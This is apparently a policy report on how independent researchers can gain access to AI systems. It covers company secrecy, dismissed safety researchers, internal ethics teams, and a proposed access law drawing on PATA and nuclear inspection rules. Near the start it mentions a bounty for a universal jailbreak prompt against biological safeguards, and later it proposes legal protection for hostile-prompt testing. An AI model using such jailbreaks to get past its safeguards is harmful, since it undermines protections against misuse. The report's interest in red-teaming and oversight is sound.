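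Limits on publication can be much tighter. In July 2026 OpenAI offered $50,000 to anyone who found a single prompt that could get past its safeguards on every question in a biological safety test. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to OpenAI (2026). Secrecy is easy to justify for a prompt that could help someone make a biological weapon, but depending on its wording, an agreement could also cover statistics on how often the safeguards fail, which are harder to justify keeping secret.

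Money and access can affect a report even when nobody censors it. An audit firm that gets a third of its income from one developer could lose that income after a harsh report, because the developer can choose another auditor the next year. A university researcher who criticised the same developer would keep their salary, but might lose the access needed for their next study. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but still had to accept that the company could redact its report.

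How companies select researchers can be a problem before any research begins. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programmes. Some applicants never received an answer. An impression is weak evidence of favouritism, and a shortage of staff to process applications may be part of the explanation. But when a company doesn't explain its refusals, rejected critics can't tell whether it excluded them for their views.

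### Employees who speak out

Employees usually face stricter limits than outsiders. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of ethics work at technology companies, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded, although the researchers had promised to change their names.

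Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. Managers told her to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, or to remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the authors had submitted it too late for proper review and had ignored relevant research. Gebru said she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

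The paper still appeared in 2021. One co-author, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, did not need Google's permission to publish.

In October 2026, in a dispute over contact with outsiders, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had disclosed.

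The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

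Without the messages, outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety. But the three also feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, outside evaluators would also learn less, because they rely on staff to tell them what isn't in the documents.

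An employer can take away an employee's salary and access at the same time, while an outsider who angers the company usually loses only access.

### When internal teams change a product

Ali and colleagues found that most product teams were friendly to ethics staff but did not always act on their advice. The staff could seldom order a change, so they had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. For example, if an evaluation showed that the training data was flawed, fixing it meant paying for new data or for relabelling the existing data, and might delay the launch.

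Success therefore depended heavily on personal skill. One interviewee, whom the study calls Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another, Dave, found out which members of a team had the most influence before presenting results. Some teams feared that changes would make their models less accurate, although Dave had not seen this happen.

Company targets were a common reason for overruling ethics staff. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, was asked to help prove that some features did harm. The proof had to show that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. James never saw anyone show this. The company already measured engagement but lacked good data on the harm.

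Ethics staff had more influence when they joined a project early. While a team is still discussing an idea, it can choose different data or decide not to use AI at all. After it has trained the model, following the same advice may mean starting again a few weeks before launch. Teams often consulted ethics staff only at that stage, so the staff seemed to be causing the delay. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They usually viewed this system favourably, as a way to catch problems that might otherwise have been missed.

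The interviews covered 25 volunteers, so they cannot show how often companies overrule their ethics staff, and they took place before the latest AI systems existed. But a 2025 study, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, also found that resistance from project staff was a bigger problem than poor tools. Some companies, including Microsoft, have since made their reviews more formal, but they rarely publish how many launches those reviews stop.

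### Whether outsiders can have the same effect

Outside advice is also easy to ignore. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure would include an auditor who had just one suggestion out of 50 rejected, so the share of recommendations ignored could be much lower.

Outsiders have nevertheless changed products. Microsoft fixed the gap in Copilot's audit logs after outside researchers found it. The fault was clear, the repair was limited, and the company had no obvious reason to resist. OpenAI's wider safe harbour is another example of outside influence, though it changed a policy rather than a model.

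Companies may find it harder to accept a finding that challenges the purpose of a system. The maker of the US health algorithm did accept that its product was biased, but by then hospitals had been using it on patients. An internal reviewer could have prevented the harm by questioning the choice of costs as a target.

Public authorities can compel as well as persuade. Rotterdam suspended its welfare-fraud model after criticism from government-backed auditors. X could not ignore a fine from the European Commission the way a product manager can ignore a colleague's objection. But the case against X took years, while an internal team can sometimes get a design changed in one meeting.

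Outside pressure may also strengthen internal teams. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics more seriously, especially if it came with fines. Someone like James would then have to weigh a fine against the income from a harmful feature. But some worried that uniform rules could backfire, for example by making every platform collect data on its users' race or sex.

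### Knowing the context and being free to speak

Supporters of internal teams argue that employees do better work because they know how a system was developed. That knowledge does matter. In Rotterdam, for example, the code included a bias test, but only officials could tell journalists that nobody had ever run it.

But ethics staff do not always have such knowledge. James had three managers in three months because the company kept reorganising, and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

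Knowing a company well can also make people too confident in it. A director whom the study calls Siva had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised Siva's part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

The argument for outsiders is that they can say what employees can't. The academics who criticised Siva's company did not need its approval, and Bender could publish a paper that Google wanted its own staff to withdraw. But this freedom helps only people who have something to report, and those who are freest to speak often have the least access. Any independent researcher could have criticised Anthropic's monitoring in October 2026, but METR had stronger grounds because it had read the examples that Anthropic left out of its public report.

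## What a researcher access law for high-risk AI could say

A law could give independent researchers more evidence by letting them apply to examine an AI system. No law in the EU or Illinois yet lets them do this for a hiring tool or a credit model, and the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 would not either. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), for example, proposes that regulators make only large online platforms share data on behaviour and networks with independent researchers. The FRONTIER Act and California's ASSURE Act would give access to AI companies to verifiers and evaluators, who work on questions set by law.

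The most detailed American model is a social media bill, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), or PATA. Researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), and platforms would have to supply data for the projects the NSF approved. Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy reintroduced the bill in December 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. PRIA's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation, describes the same basic design and lists no votes on the bill. Even if the bill lapses, legislators could adapt its clauses to AI and combine them with parts of EU law and evaluators' own proposals.

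### Who qualifies, and for what purpose

An early version of PATA covered only university researchers, according to a comparison of bills by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022). The 2023 text added US non-profits and excluded anyone affiliated with a law enforcement or intelligence agency. A non-profit newsroom in Chicago could therefore apply, but one in Amsterdam could not. The EU's Digital Services Act accepts researchers from any country, but those who want non-public data must belong to a research organisation.

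Accreditation is another option. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates for auditors of frontier AI. Certificates make sense for people who will handle a frontier model's weights, but they could shut out a sociologist with one good question about a hiring tool.

Any of these rules would need a check on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Under that standard, an evaluator could be negotiating a much better-paid job with a company while writing the report on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Long cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people who know the systems best, so a law could require them only for the deepest access and require only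 disclosure for ordinary requests.

If the purpose clause is too narrow, it can do as much damage as the eligibility clause. New York City's audits of hiring tools cover sex, race and ethnicity, so a researcher with the same mandate could not study disability. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the New York law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. PATA has a broader test, which requires a project to be non-commercial, serve the public interest and aim to study activity on a platform. An AI law could keep the first two conditions but replace the third, allowing any study of whether a system harms health, safety or rights, or whether the company's safeguards work. Reviewers would then have more weak applications to read.

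### Which systems and companies

PATA applies to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. That threshold would not work for hiring software, because its users are employers. A product with 2,000 customers could score millions of applicants, none of whom has an account. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Illinois, would miss almost every hiring, credit and welfare tool.

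The EU's AI Act instead lists uses, such as recruitment and access to essential services. Such a list covers small but harmful systems, but also three-person companies that could not cope with many requests. A law could therefore define high-risk systems by use and frontier models by performance, and limit small vendors' duties to answering queries and handing over documents they already have. The number of people a vendor's systems assess would be a better measure of its size than revenue, since a cheap tool can reject as many applicants as an expensive one.

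The duty also has to cover every company that holds part of the evidence, including the employers that use a hiring tool and the developer of any model the vendor rents. A request to the vendor alone would miss the evidence that the others hold.

### What researchers may request

Under PATA, researchers can get data only if they need it, the platform is able to provide it, providing it would not be an undue burden, the request is proportionate, and the data is not available some other way. The bill excludes private messages, precise locations and biometric data such as fingerprints and voiceprints. If an AI law copied the biometric exclusion, it could keep researchers from the data they need to study a tool that analyses applicants' voices in video interviews. Requiring researchers to work with such data in a secure environment would protect it and still allow the study.

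The bill also covers only data and information, so an AI law would have to add a right to query the system.

Brundage and colleagues offer a way to match access to the conclusion an auditor wants to draw. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident readers can be in an audit's findings:

- At level 1, the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and speak mainly about a particular system.
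- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less for granted. At level 4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so nobody could yet comply with a law that demanded proof of no deception. The levels also describe degrees of confidence rather than which files a researcher can see, so a company and a researcher could agree on level 2 and still argue about whether it includes the complaints database.

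A law could combine a list of what researchers may request with a rule that stronger conclusions justify deeper requests. The list could start with queries that return scores, followed by records of outcomes, design and test documents, and written answers from staff. Researchers who wanted access to a model's internal activity or weights would have to show why the items on the list could not answer their question.

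Researchers also need to know what data exists, as *Puppets or partners?* points out. PATA would make platforms publish "data dictionaries" of their significant datasets, much like the EU's catalogues. Because such lists can be superficial, the law could also let researchers meet an employee who knows the data before they submit their final request. The meeting would take an hour or two and could save months of correspondence, provided the regulator kept a record of what the employee told the researchers.

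### Who decides, and by when

PATA divides the decision between two agencies. The NSF would judge a project's scientific merit and, in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), decide what data the project needs. The FTC would assess the privacy and security risks and set the safeguards. The project would also need clearance from a research ethics board, unless it was exempt. This puts each question before people who understand it, but the bill's rules on applications set no deadline for a decision. The EU gives the whole decision to one national regulator, which normally has 80 working days to decide.

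The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body under federal oversight that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose its own. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's dismissal of a member of the FTC, the agency on which PATA depends. A government hostile to a line of research could use its influence over the FTC to impose safeguards that no university could meet. The clearinghouse is meant for auditors but could also take researchers' applications, though nobody would get access until the new institution had been created.

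Whoever decides, different kinds of request should have different deadlines. Sending invented CVs to a hiring tool exposes no personal data, so a regulator could reasonably decide such a request within 20 working days. If it missed that deadline, the request could go ahead automatically. Requests for real applicants' records need the longer EU limit and an explicit decision.

### Where the work happens and who pays

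Researchers can do low-risk work on their own computers and study personal records in a secure environment. PATA would let the FTC require such an environment, along with access and keystroke logs. Keystroke logs could help trace a leak, but they also reveal which theories a researcher is testing, so the regulator, not the company under study, should hold them.

Lack of money can block access as effectively as a refusal. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers need data to win grants, but need grants to pay for the time and legal help required to apply for data. Early-career researchers and those at poorer institutions suffer most. A regulator could break the cycle by giving researchers provisional approval that they can show to funders.

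For computing, there are at least three options:

- The company pays, as the operator of a secure environment does under the Digital Services Act. This is simple but could be a heavy burden on a small vendor.
- The researcher pays. This discourages frivolous requests, and it is affordable for queries to a hiring tool but not for long experiments on a frontier model.
- A shared fund pays. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an industry fee for audits, which would separate the payment from the company under examination. But the fee would be opt-in, so companies that dislike scrutiny could decline to contribute.

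A compulsory fee scaled to revenue would avoid the weakness in the third option. Until such a fund exists, the law could require companies to give researchers a fixed number of free queries and let the regulator decide how to split any cost beyond that.

### What researchers may publish

Under PATA, the FTC would review every analysis before publication to check that it did not expose personal information or trade secrets. That would take the decision away from the company, an improvement on the redaction rules in Illinois. But the agency could also delay criticism of a company or of its own policies, and the bill sets no time limit for the review.

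The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter suggests a narrower rule for embedded evaluators. Companies could redact material for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. But the company would still decide what to redact. A compromise would give the company 30 days to propose redactions on those grounds, let the regulator rule on disputed ones, and allow publication if the regulator did not answer in time. Error rates and other overall statistics should be exempt from redaction, unless they would identify someone, because they are usually what the public most needs to know.

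Other scientists must also be able to check the work. PATA handles this well. The FTC could order researchers to delete the data after a project, but would have to let them keep enough information for others to repeat the study with official approval.

One clause in the bill forbids government bodies to seek the data from the researchers. This reassures people who fear that the government could use a research programme for surveillance. In an AI law, the same clause would also stop an equality regulator from asking the researchers for the records behind a finding of discrimination. The law could make an exception for regulators investigating the company, while keeping the ban for police, immigration and intelligence agencies.

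### Appeals and penalties

Under PATA, a platform could appeal against an approved project on the grounds that it cannot provide the data, that access would seriously weaken security or privacy, or that the safeguards are inadequate. The appeal would go to the NSF and the FTC, and neither side could ask a court to review whether a project qualifies. Ruling out court review would prevent a rich company from delaying a study for years. But rejected researchers could not appeal, so an agency could turn down an unwelcome project for a bad reason without having to defend the decision.

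If a platform gave approved researchers incomplete data, they or their university could ask a court to order the rest, or petition the FTC to act. The platform could cut off access only if it reasonably believed the researchers were breaking the safeguards, and the FTC would then review its decision. EU researchers depend on the regulator for enforcement, so an AI law should copy these provisions. It should also let rejected applicants appeal to a small panel, with a decision due within, say, 30 working days.

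PATA treats a refusal to provide data as an unfair or deceptive business practice. An early draft would also have amended Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, to make platforms liable if they withheld data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Document*. That would have been a serious threat to Facebook but would mean little to a hiring vendor, because its scores are its own work rather than users' posts. Fines based on turnover, which the EU uses, fit AI companies better, and a daily fine is more useful than a single large one because the total grows with each day the company delays.

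Researchers who broke PATA's safeguards, even through negligence, could also face civil and criminal enforcement under existing laws. Threatening to prosecute carelessness would probably do more to alarm university lawyers than to improve security. Loss of access and civil penalties should be enough for honest mistakes, with prosecution reserved for people who deliberately leak or misuse data.

PATA also contains a safe harbour that researchers can use without applying. It would protect people who automatically collect public information, use data donated by volunteers or create research accounts, if they inform the public about matters of public concern, protect users' privacy and don't overload the service. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, quoted by the Office of Senator Chris Coons in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media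 transparency* (2026), said journalists and researchers now study platforms "under the threat of serious legal liability". An AI safe harbour would have to explicitly mention invented applicants and hostile prompts, the methods most likely to break a company's terms.

### A clause on employee-level access

American nuclear law has for decades required plants to give inspectors nearly the same access as employees. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors must get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*. A parallel rule in the eCFR, an online edition of US federal regulations, also requires adequate office space on site.

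In 1979 Wisconsin Electric told the NRC that it would provide "equivalent" access to its plant by holding an entrance meeting and then providing an escort. It considered the delay minor and worried about who would pay for any damage an inspector caused. The NRC's lawyers agreed that inspectors not based at the plant could need an escort in vital, radioactive or contaminated areas. Inspectors would also have to complete any training that employees did. But elsewhere, once they knew the site, they could walk in alone, and any delay at the gate beyond what regular employees faced was a violation, as NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities* records.

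That test works because it compares two things anyone can measure. An AI law could do the same by naming a comparator, such as the head of the company's own model-testing team. The regulator could then check:

- whether the evaluator's account has the same permissions as the comparator's;
- how long each of them waits when they ask for a file or computing power;
- whether the evaluator could have opened a random sample of the items that the internal team used last month;
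- whether staff, asked in confidence, felt free to talk.

A company could pass the first two checks and still reveal little. It might choose a comparator with few permissions, move sensitive discussions to a channel the evaluator doesn't know about, tell staff to answer only the exact question, or hand over more documents than the evaluator can review. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter tries to close some of these gaps by asking for candid one-to-one conversations and for the systems, data, tools and spaces available to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. It accepts an exception for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. That exception is reasonable for a chatbot, but in a hiring case the evaluator needs the customers' data as evidence.

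Matching employees' access is also a poor standard when employees have little access themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, so its own researchers could not use it. A clause that only guaranteed outsiders the same access as employees would have let OpenAI deny them the model. At a small hiring vendor where nobody tests for disability bias, there is no internal team whose access an outsider could match, so the clause could give the outsider nothing useful. The clause therefore needs to require companies to preserve evidence and to provide a listed minimum of access, whatever they give their own staff.

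Employee-level access should go to a few people in serious cases. NRC inspectors are public officials with a duty to inspect, and no nuclear plant could admit every physicist who asked. Frontier developers could not admit every researcher either, because each visitor adds to the risk of theft and takes up engineers' time. A law could reserve this access for a serious incident, credible evidence that a company misled a regulator, or a question that researchers have been unable to answer with less access. The regulator would choose the evaluators, and at least one could come from a university. Most studies of hiring, credit and welfare tools would never need employee-level access.

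### Objections from companies and civil-society groups

Professional auditors are not a full substitute for researchers with a right of access, though companies that already accept outside scrutiny in principle could argue that they are. OpenAI has endorsed third-party safety reviews, and several developers have invited evaluators in. But auditors don't always get the information they need. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists access to information among the main challenges facing the auditing market, alongside quality, skills and innovation. Auditors also answer the questions they are hired to answer, and nobody had hired Obermeyer and colleagues to study whether a health algorithm used cost as a measure of illness.

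Companies have a better argument about volume and liability. A right open to anyone at a university may produce hundreds of requests, and a company that hands over personal records could be sued if a researcher loses them. To reduce the volume, a regulator could combine similar requests, and PATA would let groups of researchers apply together for a series of projects. A yearly limit on requests to small vendors would also help, though a company should not be able to fill its quota with friendly academics. On liability, PATA would protect platforms that follow the rules from claims arising solely from the release of data.

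Civil-society groups tend to worry about the opposite problem. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A company might cite an approved study of one narrow question as proof that its product is fair. To prevent this, the law could ban companies from presenting access as certification and require every study to state what the researchers asked for and didn't get. The Evaluator Forum thinks embedded evaluation should complement broader access, which is a good reason to put both in the same law.

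### Testing a CV-screening product for disability bias

Suppose a university group suspects that a CV-screening product marks down disabled applicants. The vendor built it on a rented frontier model and sells it to 300 employers. The table compares what the group can get now with what the clauses proposed above would add.

| What the group wants | EU now | Illinois now | Under the proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
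| Tests with invented CVs | Only as a customer, within the vendor's terms | The same | 20,000 free queries with scores, and a safe harbour |
| Real scores and hiring results | No right, except to records that public employers must release | The same | Records from the vendor and employers, in a secure environment |
| Design and test documents | A short register entry, probably not before December 2027 | None | Documents, history of changes and written answers |
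| Evidence from the model's developer | None on hiring | Audit summaries from 2028, on catastrophic risks | Dates of model changes, and queries to the underlying model |

At present, the group's best option in the EU is to collect what evidence it can and complain to a market surveillance authority or an equality body, which might investigate without telling the group what it finds. The Illinois audit law applies to large frontier developers, so it wouldn't cover the vendor.

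Under the proposed law, the group would start with queries. It would write 10,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one mentions, for example, a prize from a deaf students' association or a year off for medical treatment. The regulator would approve the request within 20 working days. If the product rejected only the disabled applicant in 600 pairs and only the other applicant in 200, the gap in rejection rates would be 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about half a point if the pairs are independent. The group would repeat some of the tests through an ordinary customer account in case the vendor had treated the research account differently.

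This result would show that the product reacts to signs of disability, but not how often real applicants include such signs or what happens to those applicants afterwards, so the group next asks for records. Even with a legal right to the records, the researchers could identify only applicants who disclosed a disability, and these people may differ from those who keep it private. If 400,000 people applied and 2 per cent disclosed a disability to the employer, the researchers would have 8,000 records, and splitting these by type of disability would leave some categories very small. The researchers could also ask disability organisations to find volunteers to donate their own application records, which a safe harbour like PATA's would protect.

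The group would then look for the cause. It could send the same pairs to the underlying model to see whether the bias was already there or appeared after the vendor adapted the model. The vendor's documents might show that its staff had tested for sex and race but never for disability, because employers had not supplied the data. The group could also ask in writing whether anyone had raised the problem. Each step would bring the group's work closer to an internal team's investigation, though the whole study could easily take a year.

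Unlike an internal team, the group could not test the next version before its release, check every week for new problems, attend the meeting where engineers decide how to treat career gaps, or delay a launch. It would probably not see the frontier model's training data, since the paired tests could locate the bias without it. It could give its results to the vendor, the employers and the regulator, but only they could change the product or stop using it.
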